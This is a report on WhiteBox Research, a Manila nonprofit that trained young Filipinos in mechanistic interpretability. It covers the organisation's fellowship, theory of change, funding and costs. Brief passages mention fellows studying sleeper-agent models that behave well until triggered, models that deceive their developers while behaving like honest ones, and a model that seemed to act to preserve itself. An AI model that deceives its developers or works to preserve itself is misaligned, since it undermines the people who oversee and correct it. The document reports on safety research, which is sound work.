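# WhiteBox Research's theory of change: training interpretability researchers in Manila

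## What WhiteBox Research was and what it set out to do

WhiteBox Research was a small nonprofit in Manila that taught young Filipinos to study the insides of neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. It worked in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, and chose to focus on one branch, mechanistic interpretability. Clark Urzo, Brian Tan and Kriz Tahimic founded it in August 2023. It ran two rounds of a free, part-time training programme, the AI Interpretability Fellowship, and the second ended in June 2025.

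A neural network learns by adjusting its many numerical weights until its outputs are good. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, and people can't read it directly from the weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, defines the aim as completely specifying a network's computation, possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. The hope is that people who can read a model's algorithm won't have to judge its safety by its behaviour alone.

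At a two-day hackathon in 2024, for example, one group of WhiteBox trainees looked for the structures inside a language model behind its use of "has" and "have". A language model predicts the next word, so it should favour "have" over "has" after "the dogs", and something inside the network has to track the difference. A researcher can run the model on "the dog" and then on "the dogs", copy the activity of one component from the first run into the second, and see whether the prediction flips. If it does, that component carries at least part of the rule. The group borrowed its methods from an earlier project, "We Found An Neuron in GPT-2", and called its report "We has an neuron", according to a funding proposal WhiteBox Research wrote for donors that July.

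### The people

None of the three founders was an established interpretability researcher. Urzo, who was to lead the training, worked part-time as an independent researcher. In the winter of 2022 Urzo had remotely attended MATS (then called SERI MATS), a selective programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with senior mentors, and before that had co-founded a virtual reality company. Tan, who took on operations and marketing, had co-founded EA Philippines, the national group for effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Tahimic was a fourth-year computer science student who was still working through a beginner's guide to interpretability. His thesis was on superposition, the way neural networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. WhiteBox Research posted its first funding proposal in 2023 on Manifund, a website where projects publicly seek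 funding and donors comment. In it, the founders counted themselves as 1.9 full-time staff and planned to spend a fifth of that time on their own studies.

Gaurav Yadav, a community organiser who commented on the proposal, pointed out that only one member of the team seemed to have formal experience in the field, and that person would have ten to fifteen trainees to look after. The founders answered that they could manage the teaching but would need help once the trainees began doing research. Callum McDougall, co-founder of the technical AI safety course ARENA, had already agreed to advise them. By July 2024 they had a second adviser, Lee Sharkey. He was later first author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a large survey of the field's unsolved questions that brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and many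 other institutions.

Kyle Reynoso, a recent computer science graduate with a day job as a machine learning engineer, joined WhiteBox in February 2024 as a part-time teaching assistant. Tahimic left that spring because of ill health, and Reynoso took over more of the work, first as programs associate and later as learning director. When he donated to WhiteBox in 2024, Reynoso wrote that these jobs had led him to put far more time into technical safety research than he otherwise would have. The staff were therefore learning alongside the people they taught. Renan Araujo, the grantmaker who gave WhiteBox its first substantial funding, had counted on this and thought the team worth backing "as a way of skilling up by doing".

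### The theory of change

A theory of change is an organisation's account of how its activities lead, step by step, to the result it wants. Writing one out is useful mainly because every step rests on an assumption, and when an assumption fails, the later steps have nothing to stand on. WhiteBox drew up a separate document for its theory in the spring of 2024, and the reasoning also runs through both of its proposals. In outline it goes like this:

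1. Recruit gifted young people in and around Manila. Enough of them must exist, the selection must be able to spot them, and they must lack a better way into the field already.
2. Train them in mechanistic interpretability. This assumes that a beginner can learn the basics part-time in a few months, from teachers who are fairly new to the subject themselves. WhiteBox's reason for optimism was the field's "tight feedback loops": a learner who tries something finds out quickly whether it worked.
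3. Give each of them a small research project. WhiteBox steered most people towards the concrete open problems, a list of 200 small unsolved questions that the researcher Neel Nanda had written for newcomers. The premise is that practice on small questions builds, and reveals, the ability to answer larger ones.
4. Help them into outside research programmes, jobs or grants. There must be places to be had, the people who award them must rate the graduates, and the graduates must be people who would not have got in anyway.
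5. Out of these people, build a community of AI safety researchers in Southeast Asia. For that, a fair number have to stay, come back, or keep working with those at home.

Placing people elsewhere conflicts somewhat with building something in the region, since a graduate who does well may move to a hub such as Berkeley or London, where many AI safety researchers work near one another. When Yadav wondered whether newcomers would gain more from visiting Berkeley than from a new hub, the founders replied that many potential researchers in Southeast Asia would find Berkeley too expensive or too hard to get to. That is a good argument for training people in Manila, but it does less to explain where they would work afterwards. By WhiteBox's own account, the region had barely any other AI safety training programmes, let alone employers. Remote programmes ease the problem somewhat, and WhiteBox considered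 steering fellows into one, SPAR.

The whole theory of change also depends on the assumption that graduates will use their skills for safety. Someone who understands how a model works may also be better at building a more capable one. WhiteBox thought this risk was small. Its founders trusted that people who would make good safety researchers would be persuaded by the arguments in open discussion, and they said they would not support anyone who went into work on making AI more capable.

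### The fellowship as it ran

The 2023 proposal described an eight-week course in or near a top university in Metro Manila, followed by research sprints. By March 2024 this had become a five-month fellowship in two phases. Trials was the training phase, and Proving Ground was three months of guided research for those who succeeded in Trials.

Both phases required 10 to 15 hours a week, most of it in an eight-hour in-person session every Saturday. Participants, called fellows, paid nothing and received 10,000 pesos (about $178) if they finished. The teaching followed the "flipped classroom" model, in which people study the material beforehand and use the time together for exercises. This suited the short-staffed team because it had to prepare or collect the material only once. Fellows submitted their answers through an online system that the team had set up for feedback. The Trials ended with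 the hackathon that produced "We has an neuron".

In the Proving Ground, most fellows were to have a mentor from outside WhiteBox, who would hold a video call of about 45 minutes a week with one or two fellows. WhiteBox found three such mentors for its first cohort: Maheep Chaudhary, Clement Neo and Jonathan Ng. The plan in 2023 had instead been for Urzo and Tahimic to do most of the advising, with an experienced researcher advising the two of them. Of the ten fellows who reached this phase in 2024, six each took one of Nanda's problems and four worked on other safety projects.

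The selection process had three stages. Applicants first worked on Bongard problems, puzzles in which the solver finds the rule that separates two sets of pictures, and answered essay questions about two articles on AI alignment, one of them by Sharkey. They then worked on programming problems that were tricky even with the help of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The last stage was an unstructured interview, which the team modelled on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast. WhiteBox accepted 13 of 53 applicants. Those accepted were 18 to 26 years old, with an average age of 21. They included a silver medallist from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a 19-year-old with funding for a start-up, and a fluent speaker of the constructed language Lojban.

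WhiteBox's choice of fellows explains much of the change in the programme's length. It deliberately chose people with high potential over people with experience, and turned away some applicants who knew more machine learning than those it accepted. This meant the training took longer. In its March 2024 update, the team expected to cover more of the prerequisites than a course like ARENA does, and warned that fellows might not get properly into interpretability until June, when the research phase began. A good part of the first months went on general groundwork, although WhiteBox had presented the programme as training exclusively in mechanistic interpretability.

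The first Trials lasted eleven weeks and the Proving Ground thirteen. A fellow starting as a near-beginner who kept to the stated commitment therefore put in between 240 and 360 hours, the equivalent of six to nine weeks of full-time work.

### From the first proposal to the second cohort

The main dates are these:

- August 2023: Urzo, Tan and Tahimic found WhiteBox and look for money through Manifund.
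- November 2023: the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on long-term risks including AI, approves most of the money for a first cohort.
- 24 February to 11 May 2024: first Trials, with 13 fellows.
- 1 June to 31 August 2024: first Proving Ground, with 10 fellows.
- July 2024: WhiteBox posts its second proposal on Manifund, for another cohort.
- September 2024: the Long-Term Future Fund approves a grant for the second cohort, at the lower of the two budgets WhiteBox had proposed, as Tan reported later.
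- December 2024: applications for the second cohort close, on the 9th according to EA Philippines' *November 2024 Newsletter* (2024).
- 1 and 2 June 2025: the second cohort presents ten research projects at a public Demo Day, in the programme that EA Philippines' *May 2025 Newsletter* (2025) announced.

In July 2024 the team tentatively scheduled the second cohort for October 2024 to March 2025, but it finished more than two months late. The team planned to start a third round in June 2025, which would be full-time and open to anyone in Southeast Asia, and considered flying people to Manila for a bootcamp of two to four weeks. There is no public sign that this round took place.

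### How the stated mission changed

In its 2023 proposal, WhiteBox planned to train researchers and have them work as a research group of their own, with a joint blog and a steady output of solved problems. Its long-term goal was an "alignment hub" in Southeast Asia that would complement London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Later descriptions omit the research output.

Both aims still appear in an event notice of 9 October 2024 from DOST-ASTI, a Philippine government institute. *AI Safety Asia and DOST presents Virtual Roundtable* (2024) introduced WhiteBox as an initiative that "aims to solve open research problems in AI interpretability" and to develop more AI safety researchers in Southeast Asia. WhiteBox Research's own notice for a talk on 23 October, *Reflections on AI safety and governance research*, gave only the second aim, developing more interpretability and safety researchers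 in Southeast Asia. A WhiteBox Research donation page, undated but showing a photograph from the first cohort's closing hackathon, gives the same aim for the whole of Asia.

The two-week gap that October is too short to prove a change of mind, and the institute may well have been using an older text. The team had changed its thinking before the wording changed anyway. In the spring of 2024 it told donors that it was not betting on Nanda's problems being vital to alignment, and that it did not expect fellows to produce immediately useful research by the end of the programme. The problems were there to make people learn fast, so from then on "solve open research problems" no longer described the fellowship's purpose.

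The change from Southeast Asia to Asia is harder to interpret. Reynoso is on record as having mentored WhiteBox fellows across the Asia-Pacific region as well as in the Philippines, so the new wording may reflect work the organisation did, but it is unclear when that work took place or how many people it involved.

### Where things stand now

The Demo Day of June 2025 is the last dated activity on public record. Tan moved to London that year to work at Arcadia Impact, and 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team* now lists him on the staff of 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on high-impact careers. An older profile on the forum LessWrong, where he posts as BrianTan, still lists him as WhiteBox's operations director, but he has since written about WhiteBox in the past tense. Reynoso has left too. According to the speaker notes for AI Safety Diliman's *Intro to AI Safety Talk*, he was "previously" learning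 director, before a research fellowship at Pivotal Research.

All this suggests that WhiteBox has stopped operating. No closing announcement or explanation has come to light, so it is unclear whether the organisation formally closed or why it went quiet.

Other groups are now active in the city. AI Safety Diliman, a newer organisation at the University of the Philippines, trains people for both alignment research and governance. Its president, Lexley Villasis, teamed up with Reynoso and a WhiteBox fellow at a hackathon in May 2024. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026) announced a 24 May 2026 demo day for the group's first governance cohort. TARA (2026), a 14-week technical training course for the Asia-Pacific region, named Manila among the cities where it hoped to run its second round of the year.

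## The case for teaching only mechanistic interpretability

WhiteBox started with a narrower plan than the groups that now teach AI safety in Manila. In its 2023 proposal, *1.9 FTE for 9 months to pilot a training program in Manila* (FTE: full-time equivalent), it promised a programme "exclusively focused on" mechanistic interpretability. It gave four reasons. A group that specialises in one field could beat larger and broader courses on quality and cost. Interpretability gives quick feedback, so beginners can learn it fast. Nanda's concrete open problems were neglected, and solving one would be a measurable test of the training. Finally, the field was an important part of AI safety.

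Three claims are easily confused here: that interpretability is good to learn, that it is good to specialise in, and that its results will make AI safer. Someone might learn a lot by taking a language model apart, then move to another kind of safety work and find the training useful there. That would make interpretability a good first subject, but it wouldn't justify building a whole research group around it. The training could be useful even if nobody ever made an AI system safer through interpretability.

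### Going deep in one field

WhiteBox compared itself with two early-career programmes that cover many alignment topics, BlueDot Impact's AI Safety Fundamentals course and EffiSciences' ML4Good. It called training a whole group in depth in one area "an underexplored strategy" and knew of only one example in interpretability, Redwood Research's REMIX.

An underexplored strategy may be worth trying for that reason, but that isn't evidence that it works. WhiteBox gave no figures for how people fared after BlueDot or ML4Good, so it could only hope to have an advantage in quality and cost. Urzo made a better argument in a separate comment on Manifund. An interpretability paper requires some linear algebra, Python and practice in avoiding human terms when explaining a model's behaviour. Agent foundations, the theory of idealised decision-makers, requires decision theory, logic and probability instead.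 Urzo expected such prerequisites to become more demanding until newcomers might need personal mentoring from a researcher in Berkeley, and wanted to relieve researchers of the teaching. If Urzo is right, a short course covering all of alignment can't prepare anyone to do research. But the same argument would support teaching only agent foundations, so choosing interpretability needs a separate reason.

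REMIX is the closest thing to a trial of the strategy. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, ran it for a month in the winter of 2022–23 and brought in between 30 and 50 junior people. The participants tried to explain how transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, produce particular behaviours. Redwood thought it could manage so many people at once because it had a new way to check their work, called causal scrubbing. The method turns a proposed explanation into a large set of tests, though passing them doesn't prove the explanation correct.

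Some good research came out of REMIX. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how a small language model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with an end date later than 1732. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Two of the three researchers were at universities and the third worked at Redwood, so they weren't much like the near-beginners WhiteBox chose. REMIX and Redwood's other programmes also helped people into jobs. In spring 2023 ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous capabilities, was recruiting more staff through Redwood's programmes and hiring rounds than from any other source. Around the same time, critics complained that many REMIX projects had too little mentoring.

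Meanwhile the organisers were losing faith in the field, as Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt recall in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Redwood had applied causal scrubbing to explanations that researchers had published over the years, and the scores were unimpressive. During a week's break in the bootcamp, Shlegeris walked around the empty classroom wondering whether mechanistic interpretability made sense at all. Asked what Redwood should have done instead, he now answers, "not do interpretability, basically". Redwood was already moving away from this work in the spring of 2023, a few months before WhiteBox cited REMIX as its precedent. REMIX is a fairly good precedent for using interpretability as training, but a poor one for building a lasting research group on it.

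### The open problems and the "an" neuron

Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* sorts its problems by type. Some concern toy language models or small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, and others involve finding circuits, the connected parts of a network that together perform one task. As evidence that these problems were neglected, WhiteBox pointed to a spreadsheet, most likely the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, which has one column for finished work and another for work in progress. A reader had made it to help people browse the list and avoid duplicating work, and in the announcement, *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*, asked anyone who knew of existing work to report it. An empty cell could therefore mean that nobody had tried the problem, or only that nobody had filled in the cell.

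For its measurable test, WhiteBox Research decided in July 2024 that fellows would have made "substantial progress" on a problem if their write-up was at least as rigorous as *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*. That post grew out of *We Discovered An Neuron*, a winning hackathon entry by Clement Neo, who later mentored WhiteBox fellows.

The researchers studied how GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, chooses between "a" and "an". The right choice depends on the next word, which the model hasn't written yet. They first needed a prompt for which the model gave "an" a clearly higher probability than "a", and this was so hard to find that they switched from the smallest version of GPT-2 to a larger one. They finally succeeded with a sentence about climbing a pear tree and picking a pear, followed by one about climbing an apple tree and picking something. The model gave "an" a probability of 64%.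 When they changed "apple" to "lemon", "a" became more likely than "an".

They then copied activity from the apple run into the lemon run, one part of the network at a time. This technique, activation patching, led them to layer 31 and then to neuron 892 within it. Copying that neuron alone restored 50% of the difference between the model's scores for "an" and "a", while copying the whole layer restored 49%.

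The neuron has this effect because of its output weights. GPT-2 scores each possible next word *t* by taking the dot product of its final internal state with the word's vector *e*ₜ. A neuron with output weights *w*, firing at strength *h*, adds *hw* to that state, so its direct contribution to the word's score is *h*(*w* · *e*ₜ), leaving aside a rescaling step. For neuron 892, *w* · *e*ₜ is very high for "an" compared with other words, so the neuron pushes the model towards "an" whenever it fires. The researchers checked this on about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text and found that the more strongly the neuron fired, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction.

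The post states near the start that "We still don't have a full answer". The neuron accounts for about half of the effect in one prompt, other neurons also push towards "an", and how the model predicts in advance that "apple" will follow remains mostly unexplained. The post is still a sensible target for a beginner because it has a clear question, a standard method, and a check against far more text than the original example, although its contribution to safety is very small.

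"We has an neuron", by WhiteBox fellows, repeated this work before turning to "has" and "have". WhiteBox told donors what the fellows had looked for, but not what they found.

Greenblatt had once asked a similar but much more ambitious question at Redwood. He wanted to explain everything that small models with two to four layers do when they choose between "is" and "was". He found many small rules of thumb, corrections to those rules, and corrections to the corrections, with no simple way to write them all down. Shlegeris and Greenblatt concluded that a researcher who patches one component and sees an effect has found part of the mechanism, but possibly not the main part. In their experience, people often don't ask how much of the behaviour they have explained.

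WhiteBox was optimistic about beginners because interpretability has "tight feedback loops". A learner does find out quickly whether a change moved the prediction, but finding out whether the explanation is right takes much longer, and experts get it wrong. When Redwood Research removed the circuit its researchers thought was mainly responsible for a behaviour, the model performed almost as well as before because other components compensated. Other subjects also offer quick feedback. Shlegeris would like someone to train a model on a single example, see how its answers change, and repeat this many times. He thinks a curious person could learn a lot that way without looking inside the model. WhiteBox was probably right that interpretability is accessible, but its proposal's phrase "uniquely accessible" is too strong.

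### The objections on Manifund

Gaurav Yadav was about 60% sure that interpretability was "slightly saturated", while WhiteBox had called the open problems "highly neglected". Both could be true, since a crowded field can leave its beginner exercises undone, and WhiteBox had already conceded that the problems might not matter much to the field. The founders' reply to Yadav covered Berkeley, research sprints and mentoring, but didn't address neglect.

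Yadav's impression of the field has held up well. Introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin said it had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. An overview of the field, Shallow Review's *Other interpretability*, estimates the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people in its leftover category alone. Nanda was also advertising his list to newcomers, in talks such as *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, so even the exercises were unlikely to stay neglected for long.

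The founders did answer Yadav on research sprints, the short, intensive bursts in which WhiteBox planned to attack the open problems. Yadav suspected that rushing was a bad way to learn. In a reply written mainly by Urzo, the founders said they wanted to speed up exploration, because "moving around produces information", and didn't mean writing papers quickly or grinding through problems like programming puzzles. A learner would split a question into perhaps two dozen smaller ones, each answerable in one sitting, and run into the mistakes and dead ends as early as possible.

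That describes well how an experienced researcher explores a problem. But a beginner may not recognise a dead end, or may split the question in the wrong places, so the method depends heavily on mentoring, which Yadav also thought was in short supply. In practice, the fellowship gave people thirteen weeks for a project and in most cases an outside mentor, which is quite different from a series of sprints.

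Renan Araujo, who gave WhiteBox $12,000 through Manifund, warned that the same skills also help people who want to make AI more capable, and that the first programme of its kind in the region might end up "hyping capabilities" instead of safety. He funded it anyway because the team was aware of the danger and because AI was already so mainstream that one small course would make little difference.

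WhiteBox's safeguards were modest. It said it would rely on open discussion, refuse to support people who went into capabilities work, adopt a policy on infohazards (findings that could do harm if published), and expel repeat offenders. The 2024 proposal repeats the first two and omits the policy. The omission probably made little practical difference, since work on the grammar of "has" and "have" is unlikely to help anyone build a dangerous system. The larger risk was what fellows might do later, when WhiteBox could do little more than withhold its help. Tan had told Araujo that the team was working on concrete plans to address the concerns, but its later updates on Manifund don't discuss this one.

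There are reasons to take the worry seriously. Olah has explained that Anthropic doesn't regard any area of research as automatically safe to publish and weighs each release separately. Interpretability also has commercial uses now. In an interview with Latent Space, two Goodfire employees describe steering a trillion-parameter model in real time through its internal features, and applying the same tools to genomics and medical imaging. Some of this is safety work, such as filters that check a model's output as it is produced, but people with these skills have more places to use them than they did in 2023.

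### How the focus loosened

WhiteBox gave up the exclusive focus in stages. In the spring of 2024, when it recast the open problems as training exercises, it also opened the research phase to other projects. Mentors could propose them, and so could the more advanced fellows, because promising researchers often have strong opinions about what to work on. These projects still had to give fellows practice in the fundamentals of interpretability and be feasible in the time available.

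By July two fellows were interning on an Apart Research project on catastrophic cybersecurity evals. Evals test what a model can do and is inclined to do, and most of them don't involve looking inside it, so the internship only loosely met the condition about interpretability practice. Another pair was working on sleeper agents, which are models that behave well until a trigger appears. They were using sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a network's activity into individually readable features. One of the programme's two hackathon placings that spring was also for an evals project. WhiteBox Research then told donors that it might help some fellows train in evals the following year, because demand for that work was high.

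These were reasonable decisions for the fellows, but they considerably weakened the original argument. In 2023 the argument for specialising was that a group would accumulate expertise and publish results that others could build on. Once fellows were going into cybersecurity evals, interpretability was mainly a starting point, and WhiteBox never showed that it was a better one than evals would have been.

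### Does interpretability make AI safer?

The claim that the field's results will make AI safer had also become more modest by 2025. Sharkey and colleagues, about 30 researchers from 18 organisations, still expected future progress to give people greater assurance about how AI systems behave, but their review was about the problems still in the way.

Researchers disagree about how much of a model they need to understand. Those who take the ambitious approach try to reverse-engineer it more or less completely, and Redwood explained why well in its old case for REMIX. If two systems behave identically throughout training, one because it is honest and the other because it is deceiving its developers, researchers can't tell them apart from that behaviour and have to look inside. Those who take the pragmatic approach start from a particular safety problem and use whatever method helps, even if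 they never understand most of the model.

Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has moved towards the pragmatic side. In the July 2025 interview published by 80,000 Hours, he says he no longer hopes to reverse-engineer models fully, and that sparse autoencoders, for a time the field's most fashionable technique, are overrated. He sees more use in probes, which are simple detectors that take little compute and check a network's activity for a specific thought, such as an intention to deceive. He also wants tools for investigating incidents. For example, his team examined a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself and found that it was just confused.

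Greenblatt's experience is also decent evidence for the pragmatic approach, at least for now. In the exercises he knows of, where researchers search a model for a hidden problem, shallow clues have been enough to find it, and he suspects that even simpler tools would have worked. This is weaker evidence about a highly capable system that is good at hiding its intentions, which is the case the ambitious researchers care about most. The dispute is also hard to settle because, according to the *Martian Interpretability Challenge*, the field has no shared benchmarks and often accepts an explanation because it looks right.

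Much of Nanda's list belongs to the older, ambitious style of work, which is awkward for WhiteBox. A fellow who learned to patch neurons in 2024 was practising on problems whose author has since changed his priorities, although running careful experiments on a model's internals is useful in either approach. Nanda's selection of newcomers in 2025 fits Urzo's emphasis on exploring quickly. According to the notice *Neel Nanda MATS Applications*, applicants had to complete a research task of 12 to 20 hours and write it up. About 32 would get five paid weeks of exploration online, and the best eight or so would go on to twelve weeks of research in Berkeley.

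## The case for Manila: untapped talent and low costs

Anyone with a laptop and an internet connection can study mechanistic interpretability, so WhiteBox Research needed other reasons to teach it in Manila. It argued that Southeast Asia has gifted people whom the field doesn't reach, and that Manila is cheap. The 2023 proposal emphasized low costs and hardly mentioned talent, but a year later WhiteBox put talent first. It argued that Southeast Asia had about 700 million people, "high geopolitical relevance" and barely any AI safety training, so "a lot of talent here remains untapped and unserved".

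The new emphasis may have come from a funder. Renan Araujo, commenting on WhiteBox Research's first proposal in 2023, gave the region's "large population and geopolitical relevance" as reasons for his interest in it. Geopolitical relevance is a good reason to care how the region's governments handle AI, but a weak reason to teach students interpretability. A large population makes it likely that gifted people live there, but the argument also depends on nobody else training them for AI safety, and on training at home being better than bringing them to a hub.

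### Who applied

Before WhiteBox existed, Brian Tan asked on the Effective Altruism Forum for comments on an article about whether Filipinos could help with AI safety. At first, EA Philippines didn't recommend AI safety as a career. Tan believed it required a PhD in computer science from a top university abroad, and he had never heard of a Filipino who had one. Then he found three on LinkedIn who had started or finished such a degree, and he concluded that "a select few Filipinos" could do the work. A programme that trains a dozen people at a time depends on many more Filipinos having the talent and being able to start without a PhD.

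The first intake gave him better evidence. WhiteBox had hoped for 50 applicants and 12 participants, and got 53 and 13 after about a month of publicity. The publicity included an online discussion about career planning in the age of AI, which drew about 27 people, four of whom joined the fellowship. Besides the informatics medallist, the cohort included a couple of winners of international mathematics competitions and a master's student whose high school chemistry research had won a gold medal in Taiwan. Manila has people with the ability, and a new organisation without a reputation could find a dozen of them quickly.

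It is harder to tell how many more there are. WhiteBox accepted one applicant in four. ARENA, which teaches in London, made offers to about one in twenty of the 571 applicants for its summer 2026 round, but that was its eighth round and it recruited from several continents. A first attempt elsewhere is a fairer comparison, and TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* reports 46 applicants for a new Saturday course in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025. About fifty applicants may just be what a new local course attracts in a big city with good universities. The 700 million figure is barely relevant, since fellows had to be in Manila every Saturday.

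"Untapped" is also an imprecise word for these people. Universities and employers already look for olympiad medallists, and WhiteBox planned to recruit in the same places, including the country's best science schools. One fellow already had investors, and the Lojban speaker had done contract work for an organisation with an AI safety grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field. Some of them might have moved abroad on their own. But the average participant reported feeling "neutral" about becoming a safety researcher before the Trials, and ranked it among their top three career plans afterwards. People don't usually move to Berkeley for a career they feel neutral about, so WhiteBox was probably right that nobody had reached most of this group.

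### What a cheap city buys

The 2023 proposal argued that Manila's low costs would make training cheaper. WhiteBox also thought the city could attract foreign researchers who wanted their grants to last longer, as well as researchers who couldn't afford to live in London or Berkeley. A furnished one-bedroom flat in Manila cost $250 to $400 a month, people spoke English, and the visa rules were lax.

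At those rents, a year's housing costs $3,000 to $4,800. Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, estimate from the Long-Term Future Fund's grants that funding an AI safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year. Someone who could live and work in Manila on half of that could be funded for two years with the same money. But they would spend both years far from most potential colleagues and employers, and for a junior researcher that could easily outweigh the savings on rent.

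By July 2024 WhiteBox had dropped the idea that researchers would move to Manila from London. The second proposal still lists low living costs, English and easy visas, and adds the active effective altruism group, but as reasons to build a community in Manila rather than elsewhere in Southeast Asia. WhiteBox didn't explain the change. Its updates mention no foreign researcher who had made such a move, and none of its milestones had depended on one.

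### The price of a researcher

The claim that training is cheaper is easier to check. In 2023 WhiteBox asked for $73,460 to fund 1.9 full-time staff for nine months, or about $4,300 per full-time person per month, including rooms, food and other running costs. In 2024 it asked for $136,240 for 3.75 staff over nine months, or about $4,040 per person per month. The monthly rate barely changed, and the total grew because the team wanted about twice as many staff.

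The budget roughly doubled without a matching increase in trainees. The first plan was for 10 to 15 participants, or $4,900 to $7,350 each. For the second cohort, the team aimed to get at least ten people through the research phase, at about $13,600 each on the full budget, though some of that money would also have supported graduates of the first cohort. A smaller version, with 2.75 staff for eight months, would have cost $86,400.

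The right measure is cost per additional researcher, not cost per trainee, because a donor who wants more safety research gains little from a graduate who drops the subject or would have become a researcher anyway. If a programme costs *c* per trainee, and a share *p* of its trainees become researchers who otherwise wouldn't have, then each additional researcher costs *c*/*p*. Halving *c* by moving to a cheaper city therefore has the same effect on this figure as doubling *p* through better selection or mentoring.

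In 2023, WhiteBox aimed to produce at least three people, not counting the founders, who could do serious interpretability research. The $73,460 cost works out to about $24,500 per person if all three succeeded because of the programme, or the full amount for one person if only one did. For the second cohort's funding period, WhiteBox aimed to have two more fellows in research programmes, jobs or grants that they wouldn't have got otherwise, which comes to $68,000 each on the full budget.

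Holton and Yagudin made a similar estimate for AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks. They looked up 101 participants from three online rounds and found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety only after the camp. Excluding those with earlier research experience left eight who had plausibly changed course. They settled on a rate of 5 to 10%. Using about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, they arrived at middle estimates of $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher. The camp's organisers commissioned the study and Arb's directors had attended the camp, so these figures may be a little generous.

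WhiteBox raised about $5,700 for each of the 13 fellows in its first cohort. At the camp's success rate, an additional researcher from Manila would cost $57,000 to $114,000. To bring that down to $30,000, WhiteBox needed two or three of the 13 to become researchers because of the fellowship. Its success rate may well have been higher than the camp's, since it trained people for five months, but low prices in Manila couldn't make up for a low rate.

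The costs of better-known programmes cover different things:

- MATS put its cost in 2024 at about $35,000 per scholar, without staff time. Adding one more scholar to its winter 2023–24 round cost $22,400, and by 2026 MATS was quoting $40,800 for each additional fellow. These sums pay for much more than teaching. In the autumn 2026 round, MATS offered fellows $5,000 a month, a monthly computing budget of $8,000, housing, meals and travel.
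- ARENA received £245,895 (about $318,000) from a large funder, according to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024), which doesn't give the number of rounds this covered. For a single round of 30 people it would be about $10,600 each, and for two rounds half that.
- TARA spent 899 Australian dollars per participant, less than US$600. Volunteers ran the course, hosts lent the rooms for free and ARENA let the organisers use its curriculum.

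WhiteBox spent less per person than MATS, partly because its fellows housed themselves and received only $178. It also hoped some of them would go on to MATS, in which case donors would pay for both programmes. Using volunteers and borrowed material saves far more than low rents do. WhiteBox spent roughly ten times as much per person as the Australian programme, despite being in a much cheaper country, partly because its programme was longer and partly because it paid its staff.

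### Who paid

WhiteBox's money came almost entirely from the Long-Term Future Fund. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, by fund managers Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, lists the first grant under Tan's name as nine months of funding for 1.9 staff. Tan's Manifund transactions show what individual donors gave.

| Date | Source | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Araujo, through Manifund | $12,000 | Manifund transactions |
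| 2023 | Four smaller donations through Manifund | $420 | Manifund transactions |
| Late 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | $61,460 | The fund's payout report |
| 2024 | Fourteen donations through Manifund | $2,005 | Manifund transactions |
| September 2024 | Long-Term Future Fund | $93,200 | Tan's final report |

These total $169,085, of which the fund gave 91%. Its first grant and Araujo's add up to exactly $73,460, so the fund evidently covered the rest of WhiteBox's preferred budget.

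A few funding details don't match, though none of the discrepancies matters much. WhiteBox later gave its total for late 2023 as $72,490, about $1,400 less than the records show. Tan also wrote that two grants from the fund had covered the rest of the first cohort's costs, so either there was another grant or the one from September 2024 paid some of the last bills. The $93,200 has the same digits as the $92,300 that WhiteBox had been trying to raise that spring, so one of the two may be a typo.

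Meta Charity Funders turned down WhiteBox's request for the second cohort, and WhiteBox got no interest through the Nonlinear Network. The Long-Term Future Fund approved the cohort, even though it had become stricter about interpretability. Zhang and colleagues called the change mild to moderate and made it because they thought funding and hiring in the field were now less neglected elsewhere. The fund has since closed, and EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* announces a Transformative AI Fund in its place.

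### Manila or a hub

Gaurav Yadav and Araujo both wondered whether a programme outside the hubs was the best use of money. Yadav thought trainees might learn more by visiting Berkeley, but also had some confidence that another hub would be useful. Araujo feared that WhiteBox would attract too few gifted applicants, and that the same money might achieve more in and near the established hubs.

WhiteBox replied that Berkeley is out of reach for many in the region, but this doesn't show that the same money achieves more in Manila. The reply is also less convincing for programmes that cover participants' expenses. MATS pays for travel, and ARENA's 2026 round housed its participants in London, including some who had come from India and Argentina. Visas are a harder problem. Araujo gave them as a reason why talented people can't get to the hubs, but neither he nor WhiteBox gave any figures.

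One good reason to run a beginners' course in Manila is that programmes in the established hubs mostly don't take beginners. Twelve of the 26 people who finished ARENA's 2026 round had doctorates or were working on them, and ARENA describes itself as not a true entry-level programme. MATS expected to accept 3 to 5% of its 1,220 applicants in summer 2024. A 21-year-old in Manila who has never trained a neural network is unlikely to get into either, even if someone paid the airfare. A local Saturday course also lets people stay at university or keep their jobs. These reasons would apply in Jakarta or Warsaw too.

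A hub has a lot to offer later on. ARENA's participants rated being in its London office, which they shared with other safety organisations, at 9.4 out of 10, though this may be inflated because people who travel to London for a course are inclined to like being there. Many felt they had learned most about the wider field over lunch and dinner at the office. By the end of the five weeks, two were in hiring processes that had come about directly because they were in the building. A weekly video call with a mentor is unlikely to lead to a job interview in this way.

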